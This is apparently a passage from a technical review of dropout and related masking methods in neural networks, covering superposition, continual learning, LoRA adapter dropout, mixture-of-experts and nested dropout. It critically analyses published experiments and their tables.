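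$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. Four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $F\approx2.6$, because one of them accounts for most of the activity. $F$ divided by the number of neurons measures superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer holds more features than it could keep separate. In 100 toy models with known superposition, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

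The networks steadily lost features as the dropout rate rose, up to half of them. Narrow layers lost features sharply, and wider ones were less sensitive.

Dropout could make neurons polysemantic, as Marshall and Kirchner argue it does, without increasing superposition. A layer of 64 neurons can hold 64 features with one neuron each. If dropout makes every feature occupy four neurons, and every neuron serve two features, the layer has room for only 32 features. Every neuron is then polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer holds half a feature per neuron. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout acts in this way, with redundancy using up capacity and the network dropping the least important features. The smaller losses in wide layers fit this account, because those layers have spare neurons.

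They call the finding preliminary and exploratory because it comes from one kind of task and one simple architecture, and because their main aim was to introduce the measuring method. The count also depends on how they set up the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, it kept growing as they lengthened the list, so it is mainly useful for comparing networks measured under identical settings. Accuracy fell along with $F$, so another possible explanation is that the network lost features that it needed and could no longer learn. The count doesn't show how many of the surviving features served one task and how many served all three.

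### Tasks learned one after another

Bereska and colleagues mixed examples of all three tasks together during training. When a network learns tasks in sequence, training on a new task usually overwrites what it learned for the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, argue that dropout reduces forgetting because it gives each task its own pathway through the network.

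The experiments used two series of tasks made from MNIST. In the first, each new task scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way. In the second, each new task rotates the digits by another 10 degrees. The network had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and trained on each task for five passes over the data.

After training on five scrambled tasks, they counted how often each unit in the first hidden layer was active on each task. Without dropout, almost all units were highly active on all tasks. With a dropout rate of 0.5, activity was sparser, with most units active on some tasks and quiet on others, and only a few active on all of them. The activity pattern for the first task was much the same after training on the fifth task as it had been right after training on the first. As the network's capacity filled up, fewer unused units were left for later tasks.

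The dropout networks also forgot less. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the first and last of five tasks, after training on all five. The EWC method protects the weights that matter for earlier tasks, and the A-GEM method stores some earlier examples.

| Training method | Scrambled, first task | Scrambled, last task | Rotated, first task | Rotated, last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6 | 92.4 | 65.9 | 94.1 |
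| EWC | 64.5 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 93.9 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 93.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Dropout | 88.2 | 89.9 | 81.1 | 92.8 |

The dropout networks learned the last task slightly less well because they changed more slowly. Over 20 tasks, with 256 units per layer, accuracy on a task fell from its best to its final value by an average of 13 percentage points with dropout and 39 without.

Dropout may not be the only cause of this result, because the dropout runs also cut the learning rate by a fifth after every task. The other methods in the table used neither dropout nor this schedule. By the 20th task, the learning rate was down to 1.4% of its starting value, which by itself would protect what the network learned on earlier tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the schedule helped dramatically, and the main comparisons don't separate its effect from that of dropout.

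Their explanation of the pathways is also weaker than the observation. They argue that the noise in a unit's input is smallest when the keep probability is close to 0 or 1, and that dropout therefore pushes units to be either fully on or fully off. But the experimenter fixes the keep probability, so training cannot change it. They add that dropout regularises partly active units most. But a ReLU unit's noise grows with its output, so strongly active units add the most noise, which does explain why units go quiet.

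Activity is also indirect evidence of specialisation, because a unit that is often active on one task may have little effect on the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not remove units to test this. Learning tasks in sequence also differs from the setting of the previous section, where the penalty depended on all the tasks at once and could favour units that served several of them. In a sequence, the loss covers only the current task, so it does not reward reusing a unit in a way that also suits earlier tasks.

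### Task modules from a sparsity penalty

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights seems better suited than dropout to separating tasks. The penalties on the earlier two-unit networks illustrate this:

| Quantity | Specialists | Shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout penalty | $10\lambda$ | $8\lambda$ |
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Only L1 favours the specialists, because they need fewer connections.

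Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, found task-selective groups of weights in networks trained with an L1 penalty. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. It received two seven-bit inputs, $a$ and $b$, and learned five rules at the same time: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each rule had its own block of outputs, but the hidden units were not assigned to particular rules in advance.

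After training, the researchers silenced the weights one at a time and recorded how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule, they marked the quarter of the weights in every matrix that had the largest effect. They then silenced all the weights at once except those marked for one rule. The reduced network kept most of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others. Unlike the clustering studies, this test measures what a group of weights does for each task separately. The results were similar for a set of logical rules, for arithmetic on images of digits, and in a small transformer.

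A score between 0 and 1 measured how specialised the marked weights were. It is 0 for a weight that matters equally to all five rules and 1 for a weight that matters to only one. The median scores at the end of training were:

| Strength of the L1 penalty | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

At a strength of 5, the score for the third layer reached 0.88. The first layer stayed comparatively unspecialised, which is reasonable because all five rules start from the same inputs. With an L2 penalty, the groups of weights were larger, accuracy on the target rule was worse and the deeper layers were less specialised. So the form of the penalty mattered, as the two-unit example suggests.

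Shi and colleagues also reused the groups without retraining. They computed $a(a+b)$ by feeding the output of the addition group, together with $a$, into the multiplication group. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, this was at least as accurate as the full network on that rule.

These results seem to contradict the two clustering studies. Lange and colleagues found that L1 had only a weak effect on modularity, and in the experiments of Filan and colleagues, pruned networks trained with an L1 penalty were the least modular of all, with an n-cut of 10.06 on MNIST. The results probably differ because the tasks and measures did. The networks in the clustering studies learned a single classification task, and the researchers scored how neurons group together. Shi and colleagues gave the network five tasks with separate outputs and scored which task each weight affects.

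Shi and colleagues didn't include dropout in their experiments, and their method would need changing before anyone applied it to a dropout network. If ten weights carry equal copies of a signal, silencing one removes only a tenth of the combined signal. The score squares the change in output, so that weight gets a hundredth of the score that a single weight carrying the whole signal would get. They acknowledge that scoring single weights may miss redundant pathways. In a dropout network, the heavily duplicated signals would get the lowest scores for their size, so a fair test would have to silence whole groups of copies at once.

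## Dropping weights, ranks, adapters and experts instead of neurons

Dropout can remove single weights, blocks of weights or whole sub-networks instead of neurons, and what gets duplicated depends on that choice. Training spreads a signal across the parts that the mask removes independently, but nothing forces the signal to spread within a part that the mask always removes as a whole.

This follows from the penalty for linear regression. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of $K$ pieces $z_1,\dots,z_K$, each a list of numbers, and dropout multiplies every whole piece by its own random factor $m_c$ with mean 1 and variance $\lambda$. For a target $t$ and squared loss, the average over masks is

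$$\mathbb E\Big\|t-\sum_c m_cz_c\Big\|^2=\Big\|t-\sum_c z_c\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_c\|z_c\|^2.$$

The penalty depends only on the total size of each piece. In the earlier example of two identical inputs with weights 10 and −9, the penalty at $\lambda=1$ is 181 if each input has its own mask entry. If one mask entry covers both, their sum is a single piece of size 1 and the penalty is 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 under a shared mask entry also give 1, so the penalty does not favor sharing over cancellation within a piece.

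Independent masks are not enough to spread information across the pieces, though. The pieces must also be able to replace one another, that is, their contributions are summed at the same point and they can carry the same signal.

### Single weights

DropConnect (Wan et al., 2013) draws a separate mask entry for every weight, so a matrix with 20 inputs and 30 outputs has 600 independent mask entries, compared with 20 for dropout on the inputs. For one linear layer with squared loss, both methods give the same expected loss, with the penalty $\lambda\sum_{ij}w_{ij}^2\,\mathbb E[x_j^2]$. The weights in a column feed different outputs and can't replace one another, so DropConnect doesn't equalize them.

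Dropout and DropConnect differ in how the noise in one output relates to the noise in another. In the first worked example, the two sums had variances of 18 and 29 and a covariance of −3 under dropout. DropConnect gives the same variances but a covariance of zero.

Suppose two receiving units both receive the same input, with mean square 1, through a weight of 1, and the next layer averages them. Dropout on the input adds the same noise to both units, so the average has noise variance $\lambda$. DropConnect adds independent noise to each, so the variance falls to $\lambda/2$. DropConnect therefore favors copies among the receiving units, while dropout on the inputs favors copies only among the inputs.

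### Three places for dropout in LoRA

LoRA keeps a pretrained matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the update has 16,000 weights instead of a million. $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model.

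Row $k$ of $A$, written $a_k$, and column $k$ of $B$, written $b_k$, form a rank-one term of the update. The whole update is a linear network with $r$ hidden units, and the results on equalised networks apply to it if the mask acts on those units. A mask can also act on the update's input, which is the usual choice in LoRA libraries, or on its output. With $(BA)_j$ for column $j$ of the product, the penalties at the layer's output are:

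| Position of the mask | Pieces that drop independently | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input (columns of $A$) | Input coordinates | $\lambda\sum_j\lVert(BA)_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb E[x_j^2]$ |
| Output (rows of $B$) | Output coordinates | $\lambda\,\mathbb E\lVert BAx\rVert^2$ |
| Rank dimension | Rank-one terms | $\lambda\sum_k\lVert b_k\rVert^2\,\mathbb E[(a_k\cdot x)^2]$ |

Unlike a mask on the rank dimension, masks on the input or output can't push the rank-one terms towards equal loads, because their penalties depend only on the product $BA$. The output mask doesn't spread anything within the layer, because its penalty depends only on how large the update's output is. It can still encourage later layers to read the same information from several output coordinates.

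Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control*, mask the columns of $A$ and the rows of $B$ but not the rank dimension. They argue that masking the rank dimension would lower the rank of the update, making it less expressive, and would not give the sparser product $BA$ that their theory requires. If each column and row is kept with probability $\theta$, each entry of $BA$ is zeroed with probability $1-\theta^2$, which is 75% at a dropout rate of 0.5.

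The first reason applies only during training, since all the terms are back at test time. But rank dropout also shrinks the update, as dropout does in the linear networks discussed earlier. If an update of rank 8 uses all eight directions, a dropout rate of 0.5 halves their average strength.

They tested the method on DeBERTaV3-base, a language model with 184 million weights, and on LLaMA2-7B:

| Test | LoRA | LoRA with row and column dropout |
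|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average over eight language tasks | 88.50 | 89.54 |
| SQuAD v1.1 question answering, exact match | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| SQuAD v2.0 question answering, exact match | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| MMLU multiple-choice questions (LLaMA2-7B) | 40.61 | 42.47 |
| Calibration error on one GLUE task, RTE (lower is better) | 14.45 | 9.88 |

On MMLU, ordinary LoRA scored slightly below the 40.79 that the model got before fine-tuning. The gains were smaller for AdaLoRA, a variant that already prunes the rank during training. Its GLUE average rose from 89.46 to 89.70.

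These gains come partly from sampling masks at test time too and averaging the predictions. In an ablation on two GLUE tasks, the method did worse without this averaging, and masking only at test time did worse than no dropout at all. The comparison is flawed if the code follows the published formulas, which don't rescale the surviving rows and columns. The update in training then averages $\theta^2$ times its full size, so testing with the full matrices uses a larger update than the model typically had in training. The ablations also don't compare mask positions, so they can't show that leaving the rank dimension unmasked was the better choice.

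Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *FedLoDrop*, use the same row and column masks when many devices fine-tune a shared model on private data. The server sends each device a smaller adapter with some rows and columns missing, and fills the gaps with zeros when the updates return. A dropout rate of 0.5 halves the traffic. They report that dropout improved generalisation, but that devices with more time to communicate could use lower rates and did better on the test, so the best rate in this setting depends partly on bandwidth.

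Masks can also act on the frozen model around the adapter. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework*, compared three positions in RoBERTa-large, with LoRA training 0.22% as many weights as the model has. Averaged over four language tasks, the scores were:

| What the mask removes | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.60 |
| Attention weights, which set how much each token reads from the others | 91.14 |
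| Hidden activations in the MLP layers | 91.43 |
| Attention logits, the raw scores behind the attention weights | 91.69 |

For attention logits, removing whole columns worked best. Each removed column hides one token from all the others, so tokens are dropped independently. Wang and colleagues expect this to make each token's vector take in more of the context, but they did not measure it. The ranking of dropout positions is also uncertain, because the standard deviation over runs was about 1 to 1.7 points on one of the four tasks.

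### Too few masks in a short run

The penalties in the table are averages over all masks. Huang and Balestriero argue that a short fine-tuning run samples too few masks for these averages to apply. They place the mask on the rank dimension and derive the third penalty in the table. They also show that the expected gap between the loss averaged over all masks and the mean loss over $N$ sampled masks is at most the standard deviation of the loss under a single random mask, divided by $\sqrt N$.

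In another experiment, a small network was pretrained on 4,096 MNIST images and fine-tuned with LoRA on another 512, once with sampled masks and once with the exact average loss. The difference in test loss between the two versions grew with the dropout rate. It was largest after a few hundred steps and then slowly shrank, as the objection implies.

Their other argument is based on $B$ starting at zero while $Ax$ does not. The penalty pulls on $A$ in proportion to the size of $B$, and on $B$ in proportion to the size of $Ax$. In another MNIST run, changing the dropout rate altered the final norm of $A$ by about 30% and that of $B$ by more than 500%. They conclude that dropout delays $B$'s growth away from zero. However, the pull on $B$ is also proportional to $B$ itself, so it is zero at the start and can only slow $B$'s later growth.

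They trained a job classifier using Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, for up to ten passes over the data. High dropout rates gave the lowest accuracy after a short run and the highest after a long one, while the model without dropout overfitted. This fits the objection, but using the exact penalty at every step would produce the same pattern, because any strong regulariser slows learning early and helps once overfitting begins, so only the MNIST experiment separates the two explanations.

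At the low rates common in fine-tuning, dropout may make little difference. Huang and Balestriero's method, ALLoRA, replaces dropout with a learning rate that adapts to the size of the update. Adding dropout back at a rate of 0.05 changed its accuracy on classification tasks by 0.06 percentage points on average. In six comparisons on commonsense reasoning with LLaMA models, average accuracy was 81.4% both with and without dropout. But a rate of 0.05 gives a noise strength of only 0.053, and by the linear theory it shrinks the update's directions by at most 5% of their average strength, so we would expect almost no difference even if the run drew every possible mask.

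Ordinary dropout draws a new mask for every example, so training uses more masks than steps, and each update already averages over many of them. Lin, Ma and colleagues add more by averaging the loss over several masks before each update. On one GLUE task, accuracy rose with the number of masks they used in training and testing, but the extra masks took considerably more computing time.

### Parallel heads on one adapter

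In multi-task fine-tuning, developers often give LoRA several heads. The heads share one matrix $A$, each has its own $B_i$, and a router decides how much each head contributes to a given input. The aim is for each head to specialise. Liu, Chang and Wu (2025), in *From Isolation to Alignment*, question whether this helps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks, including science questions and school mathematics, with and without a router and with and without dropout. The average scores were:

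| | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 74.67 | 74.04 |
| No router | 75.45 | 73.82 |

Removing dropout from the version without a router lowered the score by 1.63 points. The paper compares this with a 0.46-point drop from removing the router, and concludes that dropout matters more than three times as much. The 0.46 applies only without dropout, and it is based on a score of 73.58 that the paper gives elsewhere for the version with neither. The table lists 73.82 for that version, which makes the drop 0.22. With dropout on, removing the router raises the score by 0.78, and with the router present, removing dropout lowers it by only 0.63.

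Differences of half a point also mean little here, because on a second set of eight tasks the paper reports 77.99 for the router version with dropout in one table and an average of 79.01 over three runs in another. The 1.63-point difference is large enough to take seriously, but the router versions with and without dropout also differ in how their heads are initialized, so it may not come from dropout alone.

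Liu, Chang and Wu attribute the result to dropout turning the heads from specialists into collaborators. With dropout but no router, the heads became very similar, with a median cosine similarity above 0.85 in every module.

The noise penalty partly supports this explanation. In these models the mask acts on $Ax$, the rank dimension, with a separate draw for each head, and never removes a whole head. Dropout therefore removes column $k$ of each head independently, and column $k$ of another head can replace it because both multiply the same entry of $Ax$. The penalty is smallest when all $N$ heads are identical, which reduces the noise strength from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/N$. At the dropout rate of 0.1 in these experiments, five identical heads reduce it from 0.11 to 0.022.

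But the heads would become similar without dropout too. When the model adds up its heads and uses no masks, every head receives the same gradient at every step, so the heads differ only in their starting values. The paper doesn't report the similarity of heads for the version with neither router nor dropout, which is needed to test the claim. The router version with dropout also had the least similar heads of the three models compared, which included a router version without dropout. The random starting values in the version with dropout were meant to keep the heads different, and this may have outweighed a weak noise penalty.

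"Collaborators" may also be too strong a word. Without a router, $\sum_iB_iAx=(\sum_iB_i)Ax$, so after training the heads merge into one ordinary LoRA update of the same rank. They can only help by changing how training goes. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary LoRA of rank 4 scored 43.21 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and the router-free heads of rank 4 scored 49.74. One possible reason is the step size. The paper is inconsistent about whether the heads' outputs are summed or averaged. If the model sums them, several heads that each take a full step move the merged matrix several times as far as one head would.

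Ordinary LoRA of rank 10 scored 49.51 with about as many trainable weights, which supports the paper's point that separate heads add little. It doesn't show that the original heads were specialists, because the researchers compared the heads' weights and didn't remove heads to see which task scores fell.

### One adapter per task and language

Dropout can also remove whole adapters. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Generalization across Languages and Tasks using Featurized Low-Rank Mixtures*, give each task and each language its own low-rank adapter and add up the ones that apply. For a question in Bengali, the model uses the question-answering adapter and the Bengali adapter. During training, they drop each active adapter at random, with probability 0.7 in the main experiments. If the draws are independent, both adapters survive 9% of the time, exactly one survives 42% of the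 time, and the frozen model runs without either adapter 49% of the time.

Each adapter should then learn part of what the other knows, while the rank-one terms inside an adapter get no push towards equal loads. The published ablation measures only accuracy, on question answering in several languages:

| Rate at which training drops adapters | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
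| 0.3 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| 0.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| 0.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 |

The validation scores rise steadily, but on the test set the two middle dropout rates do slightly worse than no dropout. Lin, Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the gains as consistent. Their ablation also doesn't cover new combinations of task and language, where adapters that can work alone should help most.

Another experiment in the same paper forced sharing by adding an adapter that was active on every input. The total rank stayed at 6, with 4 for the shared adapter and 1 each for task and language. Scores fell on all four tasks, including from 45.6 to 41.9 on semantic parsing, which turns sentences into structured commands. The shared adapter used up rank that the specialised ones needed, so the result doesn't contradict the benefit of sharing between tasks that need the same feature.

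### Masks that treat components unequally

So far every component has had the same chance of removal. Suppose instead that several components can carry copies of a signal, and component $j$ has its own noise strength $\lambda_j$. If $a_j$ is its contribution, the penalty is $\sum_j\lambda_ja_j^2$. For a fixed total, this is smallest when

$$a_j\propto\frac1{\lambda_j}.$$

If two components have keep probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their noise strengths are 0.11 and 1, so the first should carry 90% of the signal. A component that the mask never removes should carry all of it. Equal sharing therefore results from masking components equally, and other masks can favour concentrating the signal in fewer components.

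Expert dropout is a case of this. In a mixture-of-experts network, a layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sets the weight of each one's output. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, trained such networks on 82 short tasks modelled on psychology experiments. Each of the three layers had a small expert, a larger one and a connection that passes the input on unchanged. The mask depends on the routing weight $w$. An expert with a weight of at least 0.1 always stays on, and one below that drops out with probability

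$$\beta\Big(1-\frac{w}{0.1}\Big).$$

With $\beta=0.8$, training drops an expert of weight 0.05 in 40% of cases and one of weight close to zero in nearly 80%.

They then blocked the experts with low routing weights in the trained networks. The main text and a figure caption give slightly different accuracies for the same comparison:

| Training | Source of the figures | All experts | Low-weight experts blocked |
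|---|---|---|---|
| No expert dropout | Main text | 98.2% | 16.4% |
| No expert dropout | Caption | 98.2% | 15.1% |
| Expert dropout, $\beta=0.8$ | Main text | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| Expert dropout, $\beta=0.8$ | Caption | 86.5% | 77.7% |

By either set of figures, networks without expert dropout lost more than 80 points and networks with it lost about 9 to 11. In the networks without dropout, even experts that supplied 2.5% or less of a layer's output were essential. This is co-adaptation in the sense of the 2012 paper, but between whole sub-networks instead of neurons. Cook and colleagues call the effect of expert dropout on performance relatively minor, but it lowered the accuracy of the intact networks by about 12 points.

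The mask trains the network to work without the experts that contribute little. It never removes the main experts, so it doesn't train them to duplicate each other. Expert dropout also reduced the agreement between separately trained networks on which tasks need the larger experts. The correlation between networks was 0.71 with a penalty on the larger experts, and it fell to 0.51 when dropout was added.

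Nested dropout removes units in a fixed order. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams introduced it in 2014 to rank a network's units by importance. It draws a random cut-off for each example and keeps every unit up to that point, so unit 1 is always present and the last unit is missing most often. Unit 2 is never present without unit 1, so it may specialise in correcting unit 1's errors.

The earlier linear network with two units and task strengths of 3 and 1 shows the effect. Suppose nested dropout removes unit 2 half the time, without rescaling, and compare this with ordinary dropout at $\theta=0.5$:

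| Network | Average error, ordinary dropout | Average error, nested dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 carries the strong task, unit 2 the weak one | 10 | 0.5 |
| Both units share both tasks | 8 | 2 |
| Unit 1 carries the weak task, unit 2 the strong one | 10 | 4.5 |

Nested dropout reverses the preference for shared units and favours specialised ones, with the strong task first, because the best single unit carries the strongest direction.

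*SpecDrop* (Wang and Lei, 2026) makes the mask depend on the input's category. Its networks have parallel branches, and each category is assigned one of them. For CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups, it uses 20 branches and gives the assigned branch an activation probability of 0.7 and the others 0.3. If these were random masks, the noise strengths would be 0.43 and 2.33, and the assigned branch should contribute 5.4 times as much as any other to a signal that any branch could carry.

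To test whether branches specialized, they removed each branch in turn and recorded which removal hurt performance on each category most. Alignment is the percentage of categories for which removing the assigned branch did the most harm. The comparison networks give all branches equal weight.

| Data | Alignment, equal weights | Alignment, SpecDrop | Score, equal weights | Score, SpecDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
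| CIFAR-100 | 3.3% | 68.3% | 63.08% | 79.23% |
| ImageNet, 46 groups | 2.9% | 100% | 73.36% | 79.89% |
| Text from seven sources (perplexity, lower is better) | 5.6% | 94.4% | 45.28 | 45.38 |
| Instruction following, 20 groups (ROUGE-L, higher is better) | 0% | 22.2% | 0.5094 | 0.5106 |

Category-dependent weights produced specialists in the first three cases, but improved scores only on images. Wang and Lei attribute this to the categories, because each image belongs to one group while more than half of the text passages mix several topics. The image scores also depend on giving the network the correct group at test time. An ordinary network that is given the same group and discards every answer outside it reaches 85.23% on CIFAR-100 and 83.65% on ImageNet, so specialisation is not the best way to use that information if only accuracy matters.

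The version in the table multiplies each branch by its activation probability in both training and testing, so despite its name it uses no random masks. On CIFAR-100, random masks that depended on the category gave 64.55% accuracy, against 58.97% for random masks that ignored it. The keep probabilities also differed between these two runs, so the categories may not account for all of the 5.6-point gain. The ablation results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether random masks create specialists as reliably as fixed weights do.
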